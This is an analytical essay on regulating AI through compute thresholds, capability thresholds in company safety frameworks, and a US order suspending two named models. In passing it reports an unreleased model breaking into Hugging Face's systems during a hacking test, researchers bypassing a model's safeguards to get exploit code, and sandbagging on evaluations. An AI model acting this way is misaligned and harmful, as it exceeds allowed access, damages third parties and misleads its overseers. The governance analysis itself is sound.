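The executive order of October 2023 that set a reporting threshold for biological models also set a general one of 10²⁶ operations. A company planning or carrying out a larger training run had to tell the federal government, report who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of its safety tests. The order did not forbid any training run. The drafters set the general threshold a little above the largest models known at the time. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then among the largest, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶.

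The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of its benchmark results or number of users. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission start fining developers a year later.

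California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, again sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

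| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training, security and tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US export control on weights (ECCN 4E091) | 10²⁶, rising with open models | A licence to export the weights | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
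| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publication of safety information, incident reports | In force |

None of these rules restricts papers. The EU Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it requires other developers to keep a description of their training methods that officials can request. The EU and California rules also cover open-weight models above their thresholds, whereas the American export control exempted them.

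### A licence to export model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and models, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the first American export control on AI models. The government's reasons appear in the preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces. Intelligence and homeland security officials expected advanced models to help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

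BIS (2025) aimed the new entry at "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The entry, as described in ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, counting both pre-training and any later training. An exporter needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. Officials would presume approval for companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and refusal for everyone else. The rule also covered weights made abroad if the data centre that produced them used controlled American chips.

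The entry listed model weights but not methods. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or the code around it. The Muon optimizer would have fallen outside the entry even if a company had developed it for a model far above the threshold. China's 2026 draft, which also uses a 10²⁶ threshold, would cover methods too.

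The Diffusion Rule did address methods in one place, its security guidelines for approved data centres. The guidelines, collected in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), put "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the same high-security class as the weights. But they applied only to companies seeking approval, and they exempted the intentional publication of weights, data or code. A company therefore had to protect a secret training method from theft but could still choose to publish it.

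The drafters also made an exception to the deemed export rule. A company based in the United States or an allied country could show the weights to its permanent foreign employees without a licence.

The entry excluded published weights, in line with the rest of American export law. An American company that wanted to sell its weights to a bank in India, which was not among the 18 allies, would probably have been refused a licence. But it could have put the same weights on a public website, where the bank could download them. It could also have let the bank use the model over the internet, since it would not have transferred the weights.

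Models that a company built on published weights were also exempt from control unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

The threshold could rise, because the entry also did not apply to a closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model on an average of widely used benchmarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A company could then export a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations without a licence, but would need a licence for one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ until somebody released a better open model. This exemption was sensible because there is little point in guarding an ability that foreigners can already download.

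The number would have been hard to work out. Developers differ in efficiency, and "the number needed" could mean the compute the open model's developer used or the compute a typical developer would need. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by October 2026 had reached 10²⁶, so on the first reading the excellent Chinese open models would not have changed the threshold. On the second, they might have. A company could classify its own model or ask the bureau to confirm its view, but either way the answer depended on which benchmarks were averaged and what other developers had released that month.

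Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Jeffery Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told his officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and allied governments, and notes that it left companies unsure for a year and a half which parts of the rule still applied. The text remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule rescinded most of it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 and the provision on foreign-made weights among the deletions.

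The November rule also sets a threshold, but on computing hardware. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power, to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, on which a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years and a run of 10²⁴ less than six weeks. Separate sites that work as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal authority to control remote computing, because Congress has not passed a bill that would clearly grant it.

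### How fast a threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold stays fixed while training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor r each year, performance that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / rᵗ FLOP after t years. After three years, that is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if r = 3 and about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP if r = 6.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same performance after three years | Time on 1,000 modern GPUs |
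|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years |
| 1.6× | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 weeks |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 13 days |
| 10× | 10²³ FLOP | 3 days |

Published estimates of algorithmic progress span more than this range, so a drafter cannot tell whether in 2029 a 10²⁶ threshold will still hold back most of today's strongest abilities or almost none of them. The faster rates may not apply to a developer with 1,000 GPUs, who would miss some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found only at large scale. Models with the same benchmark score may also differ in their skill at building weapons.

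Growing training budgets cause the opposite problem, because they push more models over a fixed threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by the middle of 2025, up from very few when the EU was negotiating its AI Act. If officials raise the threshold to keep the regulated group small, more capable models escape regulation. If they lower it to keep covering the same abilities, they bring in more and more ordinary developers. Assuming the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, California would need a threshold of about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years to cover the same abilities, which is only slightly above what it took to pre-train Kimi K2.

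Both laws in force allow for revision. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new Act, and from 2027 a Californian agency must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. Only the threshold in ECCN 4E091 would have changed automatically, and it could only have increased.

### Research below the threshold

A compute threshold covers very large models but misses the research that makes the next ones cheaper. Scher reports that Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, investigated how much compute researchers had used to develop the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which is a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold. Eight such chips could do 10²¹ operations in under four days. Scher considers a cluster of this size effectively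 undetectable, although it is more than an ordinary consumer owns.

The transformer was cheaper still. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their larger translation model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, which eight H100s could now do in about two hours. (Their total for the project, with all its failed experiments, must have been a good deal higher.)

The other half of the innovations took more compute. Scher cites Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who say that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail at scale, so a laboratory has to test the promising ones in larger runs. A rule on large runs could therefore slow the selection of good ideas even if it did not slow their invention. But developers still do this selection far below 10²⁶ FLOP, since they can learn a lot from a test with 1% of the final compute.

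A drafter could apply the threshold directly to papers, covering any whose experiments used more than a stated amount of compute. Researchers would know whether the rule covered them. But a threshold low enough to catch the transformer, 10¹⁹ FLOP, would cover a large part of academic machine learning, because one modern GPU can do that much computation in about seven hours. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover only a few companies, many of which already keep their methods secret, and would miss most of the innovations in Barnett's list. It would also be easy to avoid, because researchers could publish the method with small experiments and leave out the large one.

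All of this is a point in favour of compute thresholds for anyone who wants research to stay free. Scher and colleagues count the same facts against thresholds, which is why their agreement has an article on research.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that a regulator needs some way to pick out, from thousands of models, the few that deserve a closer look, and that training compute works better for this than the alternatives, though they don't claim it measures danger. Training compute tends to rise with capability. It also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small developers. A developer can calculate it before training begins, and an outsider can check it afterwards from the number of chips and how long they ran. Benchmark scores, by contrast, aren't available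 until the model exists, and a developer can train for the test. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to trigger notification and further evaluation, and whether the model needs safeguards would depend on the results of that evaluation.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds, as governments have implemented them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." Her main reason is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models now outperform much larger ones from a few years before because of better data and training. She also objects to using a single number for every kind of model, because a model of DNA and a model of English can be dangerous at very different sizes. If governments must use thresholds,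 she would prefer ones that change with the models developers release and that combine compute with other measures of risk.

Hooker, Heim and Koessler agree on more than it seems, since Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy and want officials to update the numbers. The important difference between rules is what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The 2023 executive order required a report, so the developer of a harmless model had to do some paperwork. ECCN 4E091 attached a presumed refusal to the same number, with no test of what the model could do. Hooker's criticism is much more damaging to a rule like ECCN 4E091.

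Even when a compute threshold serves only as a light filter, evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter picks up, but it can't correct the mistake when the filter misses a dangerous one, because that model isn't evaluated. Heim and Koessler's defence doesn't fully answer this problem. The EU's power to designate smaller models is a partial remedy, but officials first have to suspect that a model is a risk.

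Recent cyber tests give some evidence on how serious the misses are. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which both passed part of ExploitBench, must fall below California's threshold if ChinaTalk is right that no Chinese model had reached 10²⁶. So the threshold does miss models that can help write exploits. However, Kimi K3 never took over a target, as the strongest models often did. So far the filter seems to be missing the second tier of hacking ability, which is roughly what its defenders would expect. (The developers of the strongest models don't publish their training compute, so nobody outside can be sure that all of them are above the line.)

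This may not last. The largest released Chinese model took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fifth of the threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a developer with that much compute could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in about a year and a half, or in eleven months if it falls sixfold a year.

### Compute that nobody counts

A training threshold does not count **inference-time compute**, the computation a model uses while answering. Developers have found that a model can do much better on hard problems if it reasons at length or tries many times. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, so Kimi K2, with 32 billion active weights, needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. If a user has it attempt a problem 1,000 times and write 100,000 tokens each time, the total is 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one part in 470,000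 of its pre-training compute. That would not affect any threshold even if the law counted it.

California and the EU count the compute for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the compute used when people run the model. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning gives a tenfold gain, which would let a model trained at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP perform like one trained above 10²⁶ on problems where reasoning helps. A provider that keeps the weights can limit how much reasoning each customer buys, but once the weights are public, only the customer's own hardware limits it. The November rule on data centres deals with this better than a training threshold, because it covers access to chips whether the customer trains models on them or runs them.

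Distillation is a bigger gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses it to generate a trillion tokens of worked answers, and trains a small model on them with 10²⁴ FLOP. If the large model has 100 billion active weights, generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The recitals of the EU Act count generating synthetic data as training compute, so the small model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the Act's threshold. California's definition would give at most the same total. Neither total includes the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the large model, though the small model may have gained much of its skill from it.

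For weights made abroad, the Diffusion Rule specified that a controlled model would remain controlled after being fine-tuned or compressed. But a new model trained on a controlled model's answers would apparently have escaped control if its own training stayed below the compute threshold.

A regulator could close the gap by adding the large model's compute to the small one's. But many developers of modest models use a commercial chatbot to write some of their training examples, and the change would put all those models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The developers also couldn't calculate the total, because the chatbot's owner keeps its compute secret. The rule would have to apply only above a minimum share of synthetic data, and someone would have to set that share.

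### The five tests

| Test | Fixed threshold (California) | Threshold with exceptions (EU) | Rising threshold on weights (4E091) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Yes, developers plan their compute | Mostly; officials can add smaller models | Poorly near the line; it depended on other developers' releases |
| Catches what matters | The largest models, but no research and few distilled models | A little more, if officials notice | Only until someone published the weights |
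| Spares what does not | Yes | Yes, and a developer can contest the presumption | Yes for methods and open models |
| Lasts | Only with regular revision | Only with regular revision | Unknown; officials gave it up before anyone had to comply |
| Can be checked | Yes, from chips, time and records | Yes, plus the developer's own documents | Compute yes, the comparison with open models only roughly |

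A fixed compute threshold is easier to anticipate and check than any restriction on general methods because it does not refer to methods. A company knows before it buys the chips whether its model will pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and an inspector can use its electricity bills to detect a large understatement. Finding out whether the model can write a working exploit still requires testing it.

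## Capability thresholds and orders that name one model

A **capability threshold** is a rule that applies once a model can do a specified dangerous thing, or once testers cannot rule out that it can. The drafter describes an ability that would make severe harm more likely, and testers try to get the model to show it. If someone then judges that the results fit the description, a consequence follows, such as a delay until the developer has better safeguards. Most thresholds now in use are in policies that AI companies write for their own models.

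### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if it can test for it and describe a plausible way it could lead to severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

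A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a user gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI runs automated tests on each new model and sets the pass marks in advance. An internal committee of senior staff reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study by experts. The committee may depart from the scores if it has reason to doubt the tests. It then recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

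GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Twenty-five days later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

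Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of browser flaws on which Kimi K3 had scored 32% in tests by the British and American governments. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws in the same software that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra produced a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

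This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the definition refers to "many" systems, and the expert tests OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. Somebody had to judge that the skill would carry over to other targets. That judgement is probably right, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software. Another company with the same results could honestly have concluded only that it "cannot rule out" such an ability.

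Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The company found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A finding about known weapons is easier to support, because specialists can compare a model's advice with what they already know to work. OpenAI's tests, for example, cover each stage of making a biological weapon, from idea to release, including laboratory troubleshooting. For a novel weapon, specialists have no known answers to compare with, and the only complete test would be to build it. A company that says its model falls short of CB-2 is therefore relying on expert opinion about indirect evidence.

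### Measuring the model instead of the method

A capability threshold does not have to mention optimizers. If Muon, better data and a longer round of reinforcement learning together produce a model that can break into a browser, a tester can discover this without knowing how much each contributed. The test would also capture the combined effect of ten small improvements, even if no reviewer would have stopped any of them. Tucano, which was also trained with Muon, would stay below the threshold because it has none of the capabilities the threshold covers.

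A capability threshold also catches some models that a compute threshold misses. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers legal duties, the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds in law. It covers a small model distilled from a larger one if the small model is unexpectedly capable, though someone has to test the small model to find out.

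The drawback of measuring the result is that by the time testers have a model to examine, its developers have done most of the research behind it and may have published some of it. The finding of 1 September allowed OpenAI to restrict Astra, but it could not have withdrawn any paper whose methods helped to train Astra, and other laboratories could go on using those methods. If a regulator tried to extend the finding to the methods, officials would have to decide which ones the model had "required", the same question that made export control law so hard to apply to Muon.

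Testing itself can also be dangerous. In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while its agents were taking a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and Astra's early results as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

### How hard the testers try

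OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its testers are supposed to use the model's strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also try fine-tuning the model, since attackers could do the same.

The result of a capability test can depend heavily on how many attempts the tester makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts to exploit a flaw, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. A tester who stops at 10 will probably report that the model cannot exploit the flaw, but an attacker who can check each result automatically has good reason to make 100 attempts.

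Tests can also overstate an ability, as OpenAI feared when it replaced the ExploitBench flaws. A model may instead do worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tries to find a way of testing that overcomes this, or else assumes a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

These difficulties explain the phrase "cannot rule out". One working exploit proves that a model has an ability, but no number of failures proves that the model lacks it. A company that acts when it cannot rule out the ability will act earlier than one that waits for proof, and will sometimes delay a harmless model. In August, this standard led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra for a few weeks.

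In a statute, the phrase would be much harsher, because developers would have to prove that their models lack a capability, and an official could apply it to almost any strong model. A law that required proof of the capability first would be fairer to developers, but it would reward poor testing, since companies that don't look for exploits won't find them. A binding version would need either a minimum testing standard or an independent tester.

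The consequence of reaching a threshold is also a matter of judgement. Under the framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a model at Critical until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused only some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest held-back run on 28 August. By 1 September it considered Astra's safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's advanced hacking skills.

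In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised an update before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August, after finding that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. A critic in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already complained that the company had not worked out what it would do at that level.

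The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. All of this is permissible in a voluntary norm, where the company writes the description, runs the tests and chooses the consequence. A regulator who copied the thresholds into law would have to give at least some of those jobs to someone else.

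### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, comes closest to covering general-purpose progress. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The only consequence is tighter security, mainly to protect the model from theft.

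OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, for which it gives two signs. The early sign is an AI agent that does the work of a research scientist at a superhuman level. The later sign is a model that causes a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

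A company that relied on the later sign would learn of the problem only after it had happened. By then, three months at four weeks per generation would have produced about three generations of models. The company would also have to work out how much of the speed came from the model and how much from extra chips or staff. The High threshold is similarly hard to measure, because nobody kept a group of OpenAI researchers working with 2024 tools for comparison.

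Article VIII of the draft treaty called for officials to forecast how much a new method would speed up AI development. OpenAI's threshold is based on the speedup measured afterwards, which is easier. The threshold applies to the model doing the research, not to the resulting paper, so it doesn't cover an optimizer that a student invents by hand, however good, or one that a model invents while still below the threshold. Once a model crosses the threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to stop developing it but doesn't address the methods the model has already discovered.

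Some people in the industry want such tests to be compulsory. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas, including automated research that could accelerate the other risks. Two days later, his company received an order that was not based on any published threshold.

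### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. The American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

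Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy that Bloomberg had seen. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

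The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Since Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* lists the National Security Agency among the affected users.

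The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that a particular transaction needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter also applied to Canadians and Britons. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies under the 2018 Act.

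It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends and receives text but never sees the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on enough of Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. The argument that single answers can be controlled technology would not justify the letter, because the letter named the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order.

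Anthropic disputed the facts. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. An unnamed senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

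The disagreement is partly about what should trigger such an order. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* distinguishes controls on models that give an adversary something new from controls on any model with a sensitive ability. If Anthropic's tests are right, Fable 5's behaviour in the Amazon report would not justify the first kind of control. It could justify the second, but so could the behaviour of nearly every leading model.

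### Partial relief, and how much access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. About 100 organisations were on the list, according to Nextgov. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could name its users.

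Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that exports of either model "no longer required" a licence, including exports to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releases. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

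Published accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 also became available again. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was restored, but S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, and National Law Review reports that Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

The accounts are consistent because ending the licence requirement did not automatically restore everyone's access. The requirement ended for both models on 30 June, but Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, and Anthropic had so far restored access only for the American organisations approved four days earlier. The company was still coordinating with the government over the remaining Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. It no longer needed a licence to readmit them, but it had just promised to cooperate on releases, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

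### A name in place of a definition

An order that names Fable 5 does not need to define which kinds of models it covers. There is no dispute about whether it applies to Fable 5, and a developer cannot avoid it by training with slightly less compute. The government took both models offline in an evening and released them 18 days later without amending any regulation. That speed would be very useful in a real emergency.

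Other developers had to guess at the rule behind the order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models after talks with officials, and said it did not want such reviews to become the norm. *Lawmakers demand answers* (Duncan, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members asked the department what the order meant for rival companies. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Spencer Fane points out that the letter of 30 June gives no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

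Governments often act against one named product, as when a food agency recalls a batch of contaminated meat. The agency applies a published standard that other producers can follow, but the US directive to suspend access to Fable 5 was not based on one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A capability threshold in law could provide such a standard, and an order could then apply it to a particular model.

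| Test | Critical cyber threshold | AI research threshold | Order naming one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Partly; the developer has to build the model and test it | Poorly; it depends on a comparison with 2024 | No, until the letter arrives |
| Catches what matters | Dangerous models, if testers try hard enough; no methods | Rapid progress, perhaps months late | Only the named model |
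| Spares what does not | Yes, apart from doubtful cases | Yes | Yes for other models, no for the named model's harmless users |
| Lasts | Fairly well; it does not depend on how developers train models | Poorly; the 2024 baseline will be harder to reconstruct | No; each new model needs a new letter |
| Can be checked | Partly; outsiders need access to the model and skilled testers | Poorly; only the company has the records | Yes for the model, hardly at all for users' nationality |

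A researcher working on an optimizer in June 2026 could learn from the Fable 5 letter that the government was worried about that model, but not which experiments or papers might worry it next. Officials could in principle write a similar letter about one unpublished method, but they would first have to know that it existed. The Fable 5 order worked even though the model had been public for three days, because Anthropic held the weights and could turn the model off. A similar order about a paper that had been online for three days, or about the weights of Kimi K2.7, would have failed because nobody could have shut off access to them.

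## Testing the candidate rules on real papers

Unlike an order to switch off a model, a rule on research has to work before publication, when an official has only the manuscript and its authors' plans.

Eight papers make a fair test of the rules. Five are the method papers on Adam, the transformer, scaling laws, FlashAttention and GRPO. The sixth is DiLoCo (2023), in which researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model on several groups of chips with poor connections between them. Slow connections are enough because each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others. The last two are the 2022 study that generated toxic molecules and the 2025 study that redesigned dangerous proteins, each taken together with the files its authors withheld.

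The export control column applies current American law. The China column applies only the AI entries in the October draft, as if the draft were final and every laboratory were Chinese. The expected effect rule uses the wording of Article VIII. The application list is a hypothetical rule that names new chemical weapons, working exploits, and proteins designed to keep the function of a listed toxin. The compute threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP for any model in the paper, and the capability threshold is the kind AI companies use for weapons and hacking.

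| Paper | Export control technology | China's list | Expected effect | Application list | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Transformer | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Scaling laws | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| FlashAttention | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
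| DeepSeekMath (GRPO) | Missed | Unclear | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| DiLoCo | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Toxic molecules | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Unclear |
| Protein redesign | Unclear | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Unclear |

Three of the 48 cells are catches, ten are doubtful, and the rest are misses. A miss is often the right result, since few people would want a law to stop the Adam optimizer. But no trigger clearly catches the transformer paper, which is probably the most influential of the eight.

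### The doubtful cells

Export controls do not cover the six machine learning papers because their authors intended to publish them. The two biology studies are less clear because their authors withheld some files. The regulations would not have applied if the authors had posted everything, but withheld files remain subject to them. The protein team also gave its files to an organisation in Geneva, which could itself count as an export. It is unclear whether any entry on the control list covers either study's files, and the authors have to find out because they were careful and withheld them.

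The doubtful cells in the China column come from the top-ten condition, which can cover even a small model. The transformer set a record on a standard English-to-German translation test. FlashAttention beat a training-speed record, and the draft's rankings may include training efficiency. DeepSeekMath, the only one of the eight papers that a Chinese company wrote, may have placed in the top ten for mathematics. Adam and the scaling-law paper probably reported no results that such a ranking would list, and DiLoCo used far fewer chips than the 10,000 in the entry on clusters.

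Under Article VIII, an official would have had to forecast each paper's importance. The transformer might have qualified for the applications exemption as a translation system. The scaling-law paper may fall outside the training-methods category because it predicts the results of larger runs and proposes no new method. GRPO produced a modest gain in its original experiments, and its importance became obvious only when DeepSeek used it for R1. The looser wording in the drafters' commentary would cover all five method papers and a large share of the papers at any machine learning conference.

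DiLoCo counts as a catch because it clearly belongs in the article's distributed training category. But each DiLoCo site trains with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the Adam paper is the only one that every rule misses.

The wording of the application list matters most for the redesigned proteins. A list of forbidden sequences would miss them because their sequences are new. A list based on intended function would catch them, but a reviewer would have to accept a computer's prediction of what the protein does.

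The toxic-molecule run took under six hours. On one modern GPU that would be about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute threshold. The capability threshold is harder to apply. The model proposed new poisons, which sounds like help with a novel weapon, but it did not explain how to make them. In the protein study, the ability came from design tools that were already public, so a capability rule would apply more to the tools' developers than to the researchers who used them.

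### A duty to submit papers for review

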